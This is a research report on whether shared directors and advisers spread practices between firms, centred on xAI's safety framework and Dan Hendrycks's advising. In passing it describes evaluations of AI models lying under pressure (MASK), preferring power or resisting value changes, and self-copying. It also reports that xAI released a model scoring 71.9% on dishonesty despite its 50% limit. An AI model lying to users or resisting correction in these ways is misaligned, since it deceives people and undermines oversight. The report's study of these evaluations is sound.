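| Announcing a share buyback | 1.6% | +0.17 points | Not significant |
| Issuing new shares | 0.7% | +0.64 points | Weak |
| Splitting shares into more shares | 0.2% | +1.07 points | Strong |
| Merging shares into fewer shares | 0.05% | +0.05 points | Not significant |

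The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size. The two companies shared a director in about half of the observations, so if sharing one added 0.27 percentage points for every pair, the average frequency of copied first dividends would be at least 0.13%. It is only 0.05%. Strictly, the estimates apply only to pairs whose tie ended because of the director's age, and they may be too high even for those. The result for share splits has another weakness, because different retirement ages gave inconsistent answers whenever Shi's check included age 75.

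Shi also made a simpler comparison between companies whose interlocked partner had just acted and similar companies in the same industry. Over the next four years, the first group was more likely to take the same action, by about 25% of the average rate. This difference is a more plausible size, but the comparison doesn't rule out homophily. For most of the actions, copying peaked one or two quarters after the partner acted and again after four or five, which Shi attributes to the annual cycle of board meetings. AI developers may release several models in the time a board takes to copy a dividend policy.

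When the analysis left out directors' retirement ages, pairs of companies appeared to copy each other no more, and often slightly less, while they shared a director. Shi suggests that companies with similar strategies act alike anyway and have less need of a shared director. Researchers usually worry that homophily will exaggerate contagion, but here it seems to have hidden it. The whole finding therefore depends on retirement ages being a fair test of a shared director's influence. In support of the test, Shi found that passing the age threshold had no effect on copying between companies whose tie had already ended.

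### The decline of the American director network

Even if individual ties still matter, they may no longer spread practices through the whole economy. Chu and Davis followed 2,454 large American companies and 27,192 directors from 1997 to 2010. In 2000, 17 people sat on six or more of these boards, and the lawyer Vernon Jordan sat on nine. By 2010 nobody sat on more than five. The average number of direct ties per company fell from 7.14 to 4.98.

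Losing a few directors who sit on many boards removes many ties between companies, since one director with ten seats creates as many ties as 45 directors with two seats each. In the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, the average distance between two connected companies rose from 3.21 steps in 2000 to 4.23 in 2010.

Chu and Davis trace the decline to boards becoming less willing to appoint people who already held several seats. In 1997, a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely as a director with one seat to gain another within a year. By 2009, such a director was only 0.66 times as likely, and most of the drop seems to have happened abruptly between 2002 and 2003. Accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies had made well-connected directors look overstretched instead of distinguished. In 2004, Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises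 investors on how to vote, began recommending against directors with more than six seats. Fewer than ten people exceeded that limit, but companies began setting their own.

Other explanations fit less well. Boards shrank only slightly, from an average of 9.67 directors to 9.35, and companies did not enter or leave the sample more often than before. When Chu and Davis simulated boards keeping their old preferences, the simulated 2010 network looked much like the real one from 1996.

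Chu and Davis then simulated the spread of the poison pill on the 1982 and 2010 networks, using Davis's estimates of how much each tie mattered. After five years, 62% of companies had adopted a pill on the 1982 network and 50% on the 2010 network. Halfway through, two thirds of the companies adopting on the 1982 network had ties to at least three earlier adopters, compared with a quarter on the 2010 network. They conclude that ties to several earlier adopters can no longer explain how practices spread across the network, and that other mechanisms must be mostly responsible.

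This conclusion goes a little further than the simulation, because Chu and Davis didn't observe a real practice spreading after 2000 and assumed that a single tie was as influential in 2010 as in the 1980s. Their result is compatible with Shi's finding that single ties still affect decisions. The small group of people who linked dozens of companies has gone, but interlocks remain. In Shi's broader sample of public companies, the share of directors with more than one seat rose from about 10% to 15% between 1994 and 2023.

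Frontier AI has too few companies to need such a group. If an adviser serves three of six developers and each of the other three has one tie to the adviser's network, every company is either in that network or one step from it. But the history of American boards suggests that such positions may not last. Companies valued well-connected directors for most of a century, then turned against them within a few years.

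### What carries over to advisers

Advisers have no vote, but this may matter less than it seems. A typical large board has about nine members, so one shared director's vote could seldom have decided anything. Most of the influence that researchers measured must have come from what directors told their colleagues, and advisers can talk too. The backdating study also suggests that influence doesn't require a vote, since the law firms had none. But the firms had regular access to confidential business and a recognised role in approving it, and few safety advisers are known to have either.

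Lack of time is probably a bigger handicap. Chu and Davis regard interlocks as strong ties because directors meet face to face, often for a whole day every month or two. Shi found that long-serving directors spread several of the actions more strongly and busy ones spread them less. Interlocked directors had served nearly six years on average. Hendrycks advised Scale AI for at most two years, while running a nonprofit and holding other advisory roles. He would resemble the less influential directors in both respects.

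In Shi's data, boards with more outsiders also copied more, perhaps because outsiders knew less about the company and relied more on what they heard elsewhere. Safety staff at a frontier developer are insiders who know their own models in detail and can read their rivals' published frameworks, so they should depend less on an adviser. A data company with a small safety team might depend on one much more.

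The largest gap in the evidence is about competitors. American law forbids most direct rivals from sharing a director, so Shi's pairs exclude direct rivals, although about a third of the pairs were in the same broad industry. Haunschild and Beckman found that similar companies influence each other more, which suggests that practices would spread more readily between AI developers. But rivals also have more to hide from each other, which would reduce the spread. The director studies don't show which of these effects is larger.

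Researchers also could not repeat these studies on AI companies, because the few frontier developers form too few pairs. Shi needed almost 40,000 pairs to detect effects of a fraction of a percentage point. Evidence about shared safety advisers has to come from individual cases in which someone can establish what the adviser knew, what they told the second company and what that company then changed.

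## Have shared advisers spread safety practices among AI developers?

There is no good evidence that a shared adviser has ever carried a safety practice from one frontier developer to another, though in one case an adviser's work probably reached a developer. While Dan Hendrycks was advising xAI, the company included several tests from his research center in its safety policy and named two of them before the papers describing them were public. Those tests came from a nonprofit and its research partners, not from a rival developer. xAI also released a model that did not meet the limit it had set on one of the tests.

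### The adoption record

METR says that the idea of a safety framework came from its own work in 2023 and that the first pilot was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, announced that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By March 2025, nine more developers had published frameworks (METR, 2025). The table lists these dates alongside the known roles of shared advisers and overseers.

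| Developer | First safety framework | Shared adviser or overseer | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Christiano, 2023 to April 2024 | Unclear |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Kolter, from August 2024; Christiano, from September 2026 | Framework |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | None known | |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | Hendrycks, from July 2023 | Adviser |
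| Meta | By March 2025 | Hendrycks, start date unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | By March 2025 | None known | |

Nine of the twelve developers published a framework while they had no known shared adviser, so a company doesn't need a shared adviser to publish one. Hendrycks advised xAI from the month it launched, and it still took 19 months to publish a draft. That xAI was new may explain some of the delay, since it had no model when he joined.

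Meta published its framework before Alexandr Wang moved there from Scale AI in June 2025. If Wang brought Hendrycks in, Hendrycks arrived too late to have prompted the framework.

The timing at Anthropic fits better with the idea that a shared adviser spread safety practices. Christiano became a trustee there the same year METR, then a team within his Alignment Research Center, was promoting frameworks to developers. But the team dealt with developers directly and could have persuaded Anthropic without a trustee's help.

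Testing for dangerous abilities is harder to date than a framework, because a company can run tests without telling anyone. OpenAI had published results by March 2023, when its safety report on GPT-4 described the Alignment Research Center's tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Several leading companies promised the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on their major new models (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI, which made no such promise, published its first safety report in August 2025, 25 months after appointing Hendrycks.

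### Tests from Hendrycks's center

The dates alone give little support to the idea that advisers spread practices. The content of xAI's framework gives more.

In its draft of February 10, 2025, xAI (2025) listed seven tests it might use. Four of them came from papers that Hendrycks co-wrote:

- WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It serves as a stand-in for the ability to help make weapons.
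- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory work with viruses.
- MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure.
- Tests of a model's "utility functions", meaning what it appears to value. These check, for example, whether it prefers outcomes in which it gains power or resists changes to its own values.

Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety built WMDP and MASK with Scale AI, and VCT with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Other researchers made the remaining three tests, which cover biology and hacking.

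xAI's draft also included circuit breakers, a safety technique from a 2024 paper by Hendrycks, Andy Zou and Zico Kolter. Circuit breakers interrupt the activity inside a model that would otherwise lead to a harmful answer. Hendrycks discussed the paper on *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Kolter had been on OpenAI's board for six months when xAI published the draft.

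Anyone at xAI could have found WMDP or circuit breakers by reading, since both papers were public by mid-2024. But the MASK paper came out in March 2025 and the VCT paper in April, after the date on the draft. xAI cited MASK under another title, *Beyond Truthfulness*, presumably a working title, and quoted VCT scores from January 2025. Somebody with access to unpublished research must have supplied these details. For MASK, the most likely sources are Hendrycks and his co-authors. VCT could also have reached xAI through SecureBio, which later helped the company with its biology safeguards.

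Before reading the draft, a reader might give even odds that Hendrycks influenced the choice of tests. If his influence would make xAI twice as likely to name a well-known public test, finding that test in the draft raises the odds to 2 to 1. If it would make xAI 20 times as likely to name an unpublished test, finding that test instead raises the odds to 20 to 1. These multipliers are invented, and one shouldn't multiply them together, because a company that takes one of an adviser's tests will probably take others too.

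Hendrycks also didn't need another company's consent to tell xAI about a test his center had designed, although he may have needed Scale's for MASK. This makes his own tests much easier to spread than anything he learned in confidence, so the xAI case is weak evidence about whether advisers can spread competitors' private practices.

xAI would probably have heard of WMDP and MASK even if Hendrycks had never advised Scale, the data company that helped build both tests. He became Scale's adviser only three months before the draft, after a year of joint research, and WMDP had been public since March 2024.

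#### A test with authors tied to two developers

xAI also used AgentHarm, which measures how often an AI agent carries out malicious tasks. It appears in the company's reports on Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 from August 2025, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) from September and in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) from November. Its authors include both Hendrycks and Kolter, so someone who oversees safety at OpenAI helped write a test that xAI used repeatedly.

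This is the strongest public evidence of a link between two frontier developers, but it is still weak. AgentHarm is an academic test that anyone can use. Nothing suggests that Kolter had a say in xAI's choice, or that he drew on anything he had learned at OpenAI.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

The center and Scale also made Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. It measures a model's knowledge and reasoning, so developers have reason to advertise a high score. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model as the new leader on the exam, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI published no results from MASK, WMDP or VCT until August.

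Hendrycks was connected to all four tests, and xAI was quickest to publicise the exam, the one that made its product look good. Developers he is not known to have advised, including Anthropic, also report their scores on it. A company has little need of an adviser's encouragement to publish a favourable score.

### Grok 4

The launch of Grok 4 is the clearest evidence against shared advisers having a strong influence. Other leading developers usually published a safety report with a new model, and xAI's adviser was in a good position to recommend one. But xAI released Grok 4 without a report, as it had done with earlier versions.

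Hendrycks denied that xAI had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but gave no results. Nolan asked xAI whether it had a report or would release one, and the company didn't respond. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had done them properly and whether the results called for further safeguards.

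Marks works for a competitor, and other developers had lapses too. Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the accompanying reports. But his questions were reasonable, and for six weeks nobody outside the company could answer them.

On August 20 xAI published its final framework and its first safety report, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The report gives results for WMDP, VCT, MASK and AgentHarm, so xAI had run a substantial set of tests by then. This makes Hendrycks's July statement more believable but doesn't confirm it, because xAI gave results for the versions customers were using in August and no dates for any testing before the launch.

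The framework was also late. In February xAI had promised an updated version within three months, but it took more than six. An adviser with strong influence might have got the company to publish both documents before the launch. Hendrycks may have pushed for that and lost the argument, but he hasn't said so publicly.

### From a score to a decision

A company can adopt a test and then ignore the result. MASK is the best example because xAI (2025) set a release limit based on it in the August framework.

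The test has 1,000 questions. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer. The tester then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. xAI's score is the share of questions on which the model had a consistent belief and contradicted it. The company's standard for release was a score below 50%.

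The table compares results for the version of Grok 4 offered to software developers with those for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI published its report on Grok Code Fast 1 six days after the framework.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Human experts | Release limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK (lying under pressure) | 43% | 71.9% | Not given | Below 50% |
| VCT (virology) | 60% | 28.7% | 22.1% | None |
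| BioLP-bench (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 47% | 19.9% | 38.4% | None |
| WMDP (biology questions) | 87% | 72.0% | Not given | None |
| AgentHarm (carrying out malicious tasks) | 14% | 17.0% | Not given | None |

Grok Code Fast 1 scored far over the limit in xAI's framework. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) includes the score but doesn't mention the limit. xAI wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. That may be a sensible reason to apply a different limit to coding models, but the framework, which xAI had published less than a week earlier, contained no exception for them.

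The Information reported that the release violated xAI's policy. AI Lab Watch, which monitors developers' safety practices, was the first to notice. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs it, accused xAI of violating the policy and "trying to do so quietly". The score was public, but only a reader who also knew the framework would have recognised the breach.

In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. A model might pass by answering honestly and still pursue harmful goals when acting on its own, and the 50% limit allows a lot of lying in any case. This is mainly a criticism of how xAI used the test. Hendrycks and his co-authors designed MASK to measure honesty, and it is unknown whether he recommended it as the only numerical limit on loss of control.

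xAI did respond to some results. Grok 4 scored far above human experts on VCT, and the company wrote that it had put filters on all its products because of the model's strong biological abilities. The filters block detailed help with particular steps towards a weapon. xAI credited SecureBio, RAND, the standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium with helping to identify those steps. So a test from Hendrycks's center supplied part of the reason for the filters, while other organisations supplied much of their design.

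The February draft also gave example limits for these biology tests, such as 15% on VCT and 65% on WMDP's biology questions. Grok 4 exceeded both by a wide margin. This wasn't a breach, because the limits were only placeholders and xAI had removed the model's safeguards before testing. The final framework dropped the limits on these tests and required xAI's models to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

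### How long the changes lasted

xAI has published four versions of its framework. Hendrycks's work is most prominent in the earliest and almost invisible in the latest.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP and VCT | Named, with example limits | Named, no limits | Named, no limits | Not named |
| MASK | Named, example limit of 50% | Limit of 50% | Limit of 50% | Not named |
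| Utility-function tests | Named, with example limits | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Circuit breakers | Possible safeguard | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) has no numerical limits. The company promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable given all the evidence. Outsiders could check a score of 71.9% against a limit of 50%, but they cannot check this kind of judgement.

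xAI went on using the tests, though. It measured honesty with a modified MASK in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April. VCT and WMDP appear in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from July, and MASK again in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from August. The company has therefore kept the measurements and given up the public commitment to act on them.

Outside graders have not seen steady improvement. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Hendrycks advised both companies at some point before late November 2026. It would be unfair to attribute either change to him, especially as he may not have been at Meta for the whole period. A company's rank also depends on what its competitors do.

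### Other ways the practices could have spread

A deadline explains the timing of xAI's draft more simply than an adviser's influence does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit. That summit opened in Paris on February 10, 2025, the date on xAI's draft. The deadline also explains why so many other companies published frameworks at around the same time. Hendrycks may have encouraged xAI to sign in Seoul, but many companies he is not known to have advised also signed.

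The deadline doesn't explain why xAI chose an unpublished honesty test. It seems most likely that the Seoul commitments determined when xAI published a framework, and that Hendrycks or his colleagues influenced what went into it.

Public documents can also spread a practice without an adviser. To measure sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, xAI used a test from Anthropic. To measure persuasion, it used OpenAI's MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. It ran its hacking tests on Inspect, free software from the British government's AI Security Institute. No known adviser connected xAI to Anthropic or OpenAI at the time, and xAI didn't need one, because its staff could read the papers and download the software. MASK's presence in the draft is more remarkable than that of these tests because MASK was not yet public in February 2025.

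Employees who change companies may also spread safety practices. Igor Babuschkin, the senior xAI employee whom Hendrycks first contacted, had previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. People like him knew from experience how larger developers tested their models. Their influence is hard to detect because, unlike the use of a published test, it leaves no citation.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, develops safety practices for the industry. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) cited the Forum's best practices, such as its methods for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The citation was new in that version and took up part of one sentence, so it doesn't show how much xAI changed because of the Forum. xAI removed the citation in June 2026.

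#### The effect of regulation

Changes in the law had a much clearer effect on the text. Until December 2025, xAI's framework focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. xAI adopted this definition, with a footnote to the law, on December 30, two days before the law took effect. The June 2026 version also follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from which it takes its four main categories of risk.

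European law may have prompted xAI's first safety report. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and xAI noted in its August 20 report that the results covered models available to customers in the EU. The criticism of the Grok 4 launch could equally have prompted the report.

Regulation may also help explain why the numerical limits disappeared. The Information notes that SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. A company that has broken a precise rule therefore has a motive to write a vaguer one. But xAI hasn't given this reason, and it kept the MASK limit in the December version even though it knew the law was about to take effect.

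Hendrycks may also have influenced companies through legislation. If any of his work on the vetoed bill SB 1047 carried over into SB 53, it reached every large developer in California, more than he could have reached by advising them one at a time.

### Advising from inside

Hendrycks justified joining xAI by arguing that it would become a leading developer with or without him. His position also gave him direct access to Musk, and few outside researchers have that kind of access to the head of a frontier developer. By his account in Time, he raised the problem of competitive pressure when they first met, and Musk accepted that xAI shouldn't try to win "the extinction race".

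Some evidence supports this case. xAI tests its models for dishonesty and for knowledge of virology, and it probably began doing so partly because of him. Measurements can be useful even when a company doesn't act on them. Outsiders caught xAI breaking its policy in August 2025 only because the company had adopted a test with a numerical limit and published its score.

Critics objected that a respected adviser makes a company look more careful than it is. When Grok 4 launched, for example, xAI didn't answer a reporter's questions about its testing, and the public reassurance came from Hendrycks. People who trusted him had reason to believe the company had been responsible, although it had shown them no results. In his defence, he was correcting what he considered a false claim, and the August report did contain tests of the kind he had described.

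The appointment could also harm the adviser's organisation. The Center for AI Safety had become one of the best-known organisations speaking publicly about AI risk, partly by organising a widely reported statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Once its director advised a developer, politicians and journalists could suspect that the center's warnings served that developer's interests. His token salary reduced this suspicion but couldn't remove it, because friendship and access can also bias people.

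One critic suggested that he could have advised xAI privately or referred the company to someone else. Private advice would have given xAI less to boast about, but it would also have hidden the conflict of interest from people judging his public statements. Referring xAI to someone else would have protected the center, but whether it would have been worse for safety depends on who that person was. A less prominent adviser might have found it harder to get Musk's attention.

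An inside adviser, unlike an outsider, can threaten to resign publicly, but the threat is only useful if the company believes it. Hendrycks stayed through the Grok 4 launch, the MASK breach and the removal of the numerical limits, so xAI may have concluded that he would tolerate a lot. He may have thought he could achieve more by staying, or he may have won undisclosed concessions.

### Why Hendrycks left

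Constantin records no explanation from Hendrycks for giving up his company roles. She reports that Hendrycks told the DealBook Summit he used to favour narrow technical rules, and that the companies had blocked them for years. He now thought "a more blunt intervention" was necessary, in the form of a pause.

He may have left because advising frontier developers had become incompatible with supporting a pause. A pause would stop the developers' main business, and he could campaign for it more credibly without ties to them. He also said that voters' feelings about AI, as shown in the midterm elections, had made politicians willing to discuss a pause openly, which may explain why he left when he did.

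He complained that companies resisted regulation, but he didn't say that they had ignored his advice. A developer might accept an adviser's test of honesty, which costs little to run, and still lobby against a law that would make it delay a release. If that happened, he could have been fairly successful as an adviser and still concluded that advising wasn't enough.

### What evidence would settle the question

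The most useful evidence would be xAI's drafts from late 2024 and early 2025, with dates and comments. They would show who proposed MASK, who chose the 50% limit, and whether Hendrycks objected when the company dropped the utility-function tests. Records of release decisions would show whether a bad score ever delayed or changed a model.

A researcher would need more specific evidence to show that a practice had passed between competitors. Suppose Meta had an unpublished method for testing its models, Hendrycks saw it there, and xAI adopted it a few months later on his recommendation. Internal documents from both companies could show this. But those documents might also show that the adviser had broken a promise of confidentiality, so nobody involved would have much reason to release them.

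A comparison with other developers is more practical. A researcher could measure what share of the safety tests in each developer's reports comes from the center, and then see how it changes when an adviser joins or leaves:

effect = (change at the adviser's company) − (average change at other developers)

Hendrycks's arrival at xAI can't be used to estimate his effect, because he joined in the month it launched and there is no earlier period to compare. His departure is more promising. As a hypothetical example, suppose the center's share of xAI's tests fell from 40% to 10% after he left, while the average at other developers fell from 20% to 15%. The estimated effect of losing him would be −30 − (−5), or −25 percentage points. A real estimate would be based on very few companies.

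Hendrycks also chose when to leave, so whatever led him to go could have changed xAI's testing too. An adviser who left for an unrelated reason would make a better case. Christiano seems to have done so when he gave up his Anthropic trusteeship for a government job, but a trustee has little to do with choosing tests, so his case is also hard to use. xAI could also keep running the tests out of habit long after Hendrycks left, and the comparison would then show no effect even if he had introduced them.

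## What happens when competitors share a director, and what does the law forbid?

Competitors that share a director seem to learn more about each other's plans, but researchers disagree about the consequences. One large study found that such companies copy each other and earn less, while two others found higher profits. US law bars anyone from being a director or board-appointed officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, including private ones. This ban doesn't cover ordinary advisers, but a shared adviser can still break the law by helping rivals agree on, for example, when to release their models.

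### Rivals that copy each other

Competitors share directors surprisingly often, given the ban. Cabezon and Hoberg (2026), in *Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding*, studied 4,260 American public companies between 1990 and 2019, using 41,300 yearly observations. They found that 18.3% of companies had a director who also sat on the board of a direct competitor. They counted two companies as direct competitors if the product descriptions in their annual reports were among the most similar 1% of all pairs. The legal test depends partly on sales, so some of these ties were probably lawful.

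Cabezon and Hoberg mainly measured how densely a company's direct competitors were connected through shared directors, so a company could have a dense network around it without sharing a director itself. Companies in denser networks became more like their rivals, earned less on their assets and had lower stock-market valuations. They also spent more on research and development without producing stronger inventions of their own. The researchers call this innovation herding, in which ideas circulate among the boards until competitors are all working on much the same things.

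They picked out 699 technology terms from the annual reports and found that a company was more likely to mention a term if its direct competitors had used it the year before. The effect was stronger in dense networks. Because the reports are public, a company could have picked up a technology by reading about it, so only the extra copying in dense networks suggests that directors played a role.

Companies with poor prospects might choose well-connected directors, so Cabezon and Hoberg looked for outside events that changed the networks or the directors' incentives. One was the 2004 recommendation by Institutional Shareholder Services against directors with more than six board seats, or more than three for chief executives. The resulting changes in network density predicted the same pattern in products and profits. Few people held more than six seats, so the rule probably worked mostly through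 the limit for chief executives, or by making boards wary of busy directors in general.

The other event, a change in state law, bears more directly on leaks. A director who learns of a business opportunity through one company normally may not take it elsewhere. Some states began to let companies waive this duty (nine, according to a 2023 draft of the study by Cabezon and Hoberg). The states wanted to help start-ups raise money, so the laws probably had little to do with how public companies were performing. When more of a company's competitors were exposed to the waivers, dense networks had stronger effects and technology terms spread faster. This suggests that directors were passing information on, because a weaker penalty for doing so shouldn't have mattered otherwise.

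#### Why companies tolerate the leaks

The draft uses a small model to explain why companies keep directors who may be costing them money. Firms 1 and 2 have invented one product feature, and firms 3 and 4 have invented another. Two firms that share a director learn each other's feature. All firms that have a given feature then compete to sell it, and its price falls as their total output rises.

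The table shows the results for an invented case in which each feature's price is 60 minus its total output and production costs nothing. If *n* firms sell a feature, each earns (60/(*n* + 1))² from it.

| Firms that share a director | Sellers of each feature | Price | Profit of firms 1 and 3 | Profit of firms 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20 | 400 each | 400 each |
| 1 with 3 | 3 | 15 | 450 each | 225 each |
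| 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 4 | 12 | 288 each | 288 each |

Firms 1 and 3 gain by sharing a director, and firms 2 and 4 then do better by doing the same. But once both pairs share directors, each firm earns less than it did at the start. A firm that cut its own tie would earn even less, falling back to 225. Customers benefit from the lower price, at least until the firms decide that inventions they can't keep to themselves aren't worth paying for.

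Safety practices may avoid this problem. A test for dangerous abilities is no less useful to one developer when another uses it too, and a developer can more easily afford a costly safeguard if its rivals have the same cost. But a director who discusses safety at one company has usually heard about its products as well.

Cabezon and Hoberg also found that the effects reversed among companies whose products were somewhat less alike (in the top 5% for similarity but outside the top 1%). Among these companies, denser networks were associated with more distinctive products, higher profits and more valuable patents, presumably because the companies could use each other's knowledge without taking each other's customers. Dan Hendrycks's roles at xAI and the data company Scale AI resemble this case more than his roles at xAI and Meta do, though the comparison is loose.

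### Rivals that compete less

*Do board connections between product market peers impede competition?* (Gopalan, Li and Žaldokas, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about profits. It identified 1,493 cases between 1999 and 2018 in which a company began sharing a director with a competitor, and compared each company with a similar one in the same industry. Over the next three years, the connected companies' gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production) rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to the comparison companies, and their return on assets rose by 0.9 points.

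They also found 4,085 new indirect ties, in which directors of two competitors sat together on the board of a third company. These ties raised gross margins by 0.4 points. Hendrycks and Zico Kolter had roughly this kind of tie through Gray Swan AI.

Price data suggest that better management alone doesn't explain the higher profits. Gopalan and colleagues compared prices within the same company, using records of more than 2.7 million products sold in shops. Prices rose about 0.9 percentage points a year faster in categories where the company competed with its newly connected rival than in its other categories. After indirect ties, the two companies' sales also became more geographically separate, as they would if the companies were dividing up the market.

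When two companies shared a director, their closest rivals' profits seem to have risen too, which supports the same reading. This makes sense if everyone in the market could charge more. If the shared director had merely made the two companies more efficient, those rivals should have lost business.

Detected collusion was also more common between connected companies, occurring in 0.058% of pairs that shared a director and 0.004% of pairs three steps apart in the network. This is weaker evidence, because companies in the same industry are more likely both to share directors and to have something to collude about.

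Poberejsky (2023), in *Interlocking directorates, competition, and innovation*, studied companies that stopped sharing a director with a competitor. When one company buys another, it may dismiss the acquired company's whole board. The dismissed directors usually keep their seats elsewhere, so their other companies lose a tie to a competitor without losing a director. These companies' return on assets fell by about three percentage points, or about a quarter of earnings, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation*. The lost tie may not explain the whole drop, because a merger also changes the competitor, which may compete harder under its new owner. Poberejsky therefore used directors' deaths as a separate test.

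Patent data suggest that the tie had helped by keeping the two companies' research apart. After it broke, their research moved closer together, their patent output in the area concerned fell by 17%, and the value of each patent fell by 30%. Poberejsky's explanation is that a patent race has only one winner, so a director who knows that one company is about to win can steer the other towards a different project. Cabezon and Hoberg, by contrast, found that shared directors pushed rivals' research together.

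The history of Apple and Google fits both accounts. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, sat on Apple's board until August 2009. In March 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, emailed him to ask that Google's recruiters stop approaching Apple's staff, and the Justice Department later alleged that several technology companies had agreed not to poach from one another. Jobs also accused Schmidt of helping Google build phones that resembled the iPhone. If both allegations were right, one director helped two companies compete less for engineers and more for customers.

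### Directors and common owners

An investor with large stakes in two competitors may want them to share a director. Eldar, Nili and Xu (2025), in *Common Ownership Directors*, modelled this choice. In their model, a company's new product succeeds with probability

*p* = Φ((−1 + *γd*)/*σ*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *d* is how similar the two companies' products are, *γ* is how much the companies can learn from each other, and *σ* is the amount of luck. With *σ* = 1, the probability of success is 16% without a shared director, when *γd* is zero, and 31% with a director who raises *γd* to 0.5. Companies with more similar products also compete harder, but the investor still gains if the average profit on a successful product falls by less than about half.

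Eldar and colleagues tested the model on American public companies from 2000 to 2019. An increase of one standard deviation in common ownership was associated with a 66% higher likelihood that two companies in the same industry shared a director. When they followed the same pair over time, the figure was only 13%, so lasting differences between pairs account for much of the association. The effect came from investors who held large, concentrated stakes for a long time. Large index-fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard played no significant part.

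Companies that shared a director had more similar products, and their markups (prices relative to costs) were about 2% to 3% lower. They also spent less on research relative to their size and had fewer patents that drew on technologies new to them. These findings are associations, and Eldar and colleagues acknowledge that two companies might become more similar for another reason, such as a change in regulation, and come to share a director at the same time.

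### Why the results differ

| Study | Tie examined | Profits and prices | Similarity of the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabezon and Hoberg | Density of ties among a company's competitors | Lower profits | Products more alike |
| Gopalan and colleagues | A company's new tie to a competitor | Higher profits and prices | Sales areas further apart after indirect ties |
| Poberejsky | Loss of a company's tie to a competitor | Higher profits while the tie lasts | Research further apart while the tie lasts |
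| Eldar and colleagues | A director shared by two companies in an industry | Lower markups | Products more alike |

The four-firm example partly resolves the conflict, because it suggests that a single new tie could raise profits even if a dense network lowers them. Firms 1 and 3 earn more when they form a tie, but every firm earns less once they all have ties. However, prices fall in the example and unconnected firms lose money, while Gopalan and colleagues found that prices rose and other rivals gained. At least some of the companies they studied must have been doing something besides sharing inventions.

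The definition of a competitor also matters. In Eldar and colleagues' sample, about 38% of companies shared a director with another company in their industry, twice the share that Cabezon and Hoberg found among direct competitors. The wider definition probably includes companies that complement each other. Including them can't explain the higher profits, though, because Gopalan and colleagues found larger gains among companies with more similar products, and Poberejsky found larger effects among close competitors.

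The industries involved may be a better explanation. Drug companies account for over half of the shared directors in Eldar and colleagues' sample, and computer and electronics companies for another quarter. Products in these industries often fail, so a rival's experience is valuable. The price evidence comes from consumer goods, where companies can more easily coordinate prices or divide up regions. AI developers are probably more like drug and electronics companies than consumer goods companies.

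Studies of the state waivers disagree about whether shared directors help or harm companies. Gopalan and colleagues found that the waivers led to more ties and larger gains in profit, while Cabezon and Hoberg found larger losses in dense networks. Both results suggest that shared directors pass on more information when the law lets them. That is the firmest lesson for AI, because it holds whether the companies gain or lose. A person trusted by two competitors can probably end up passing commercial information between them, whatever the purpose of the appointment.

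### Section 8 of the Clayton Act

In 1914, Congress banned most sharing of directors between competitors. Under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, nobody may serve at the same time as a director or officer of two competing corporations. "Officer" means someone the board elects or chooses. Banks are exempt. The government doesn't have to show that the tie harmed anyone, because the purpose is to remove the opportunity for collusion.

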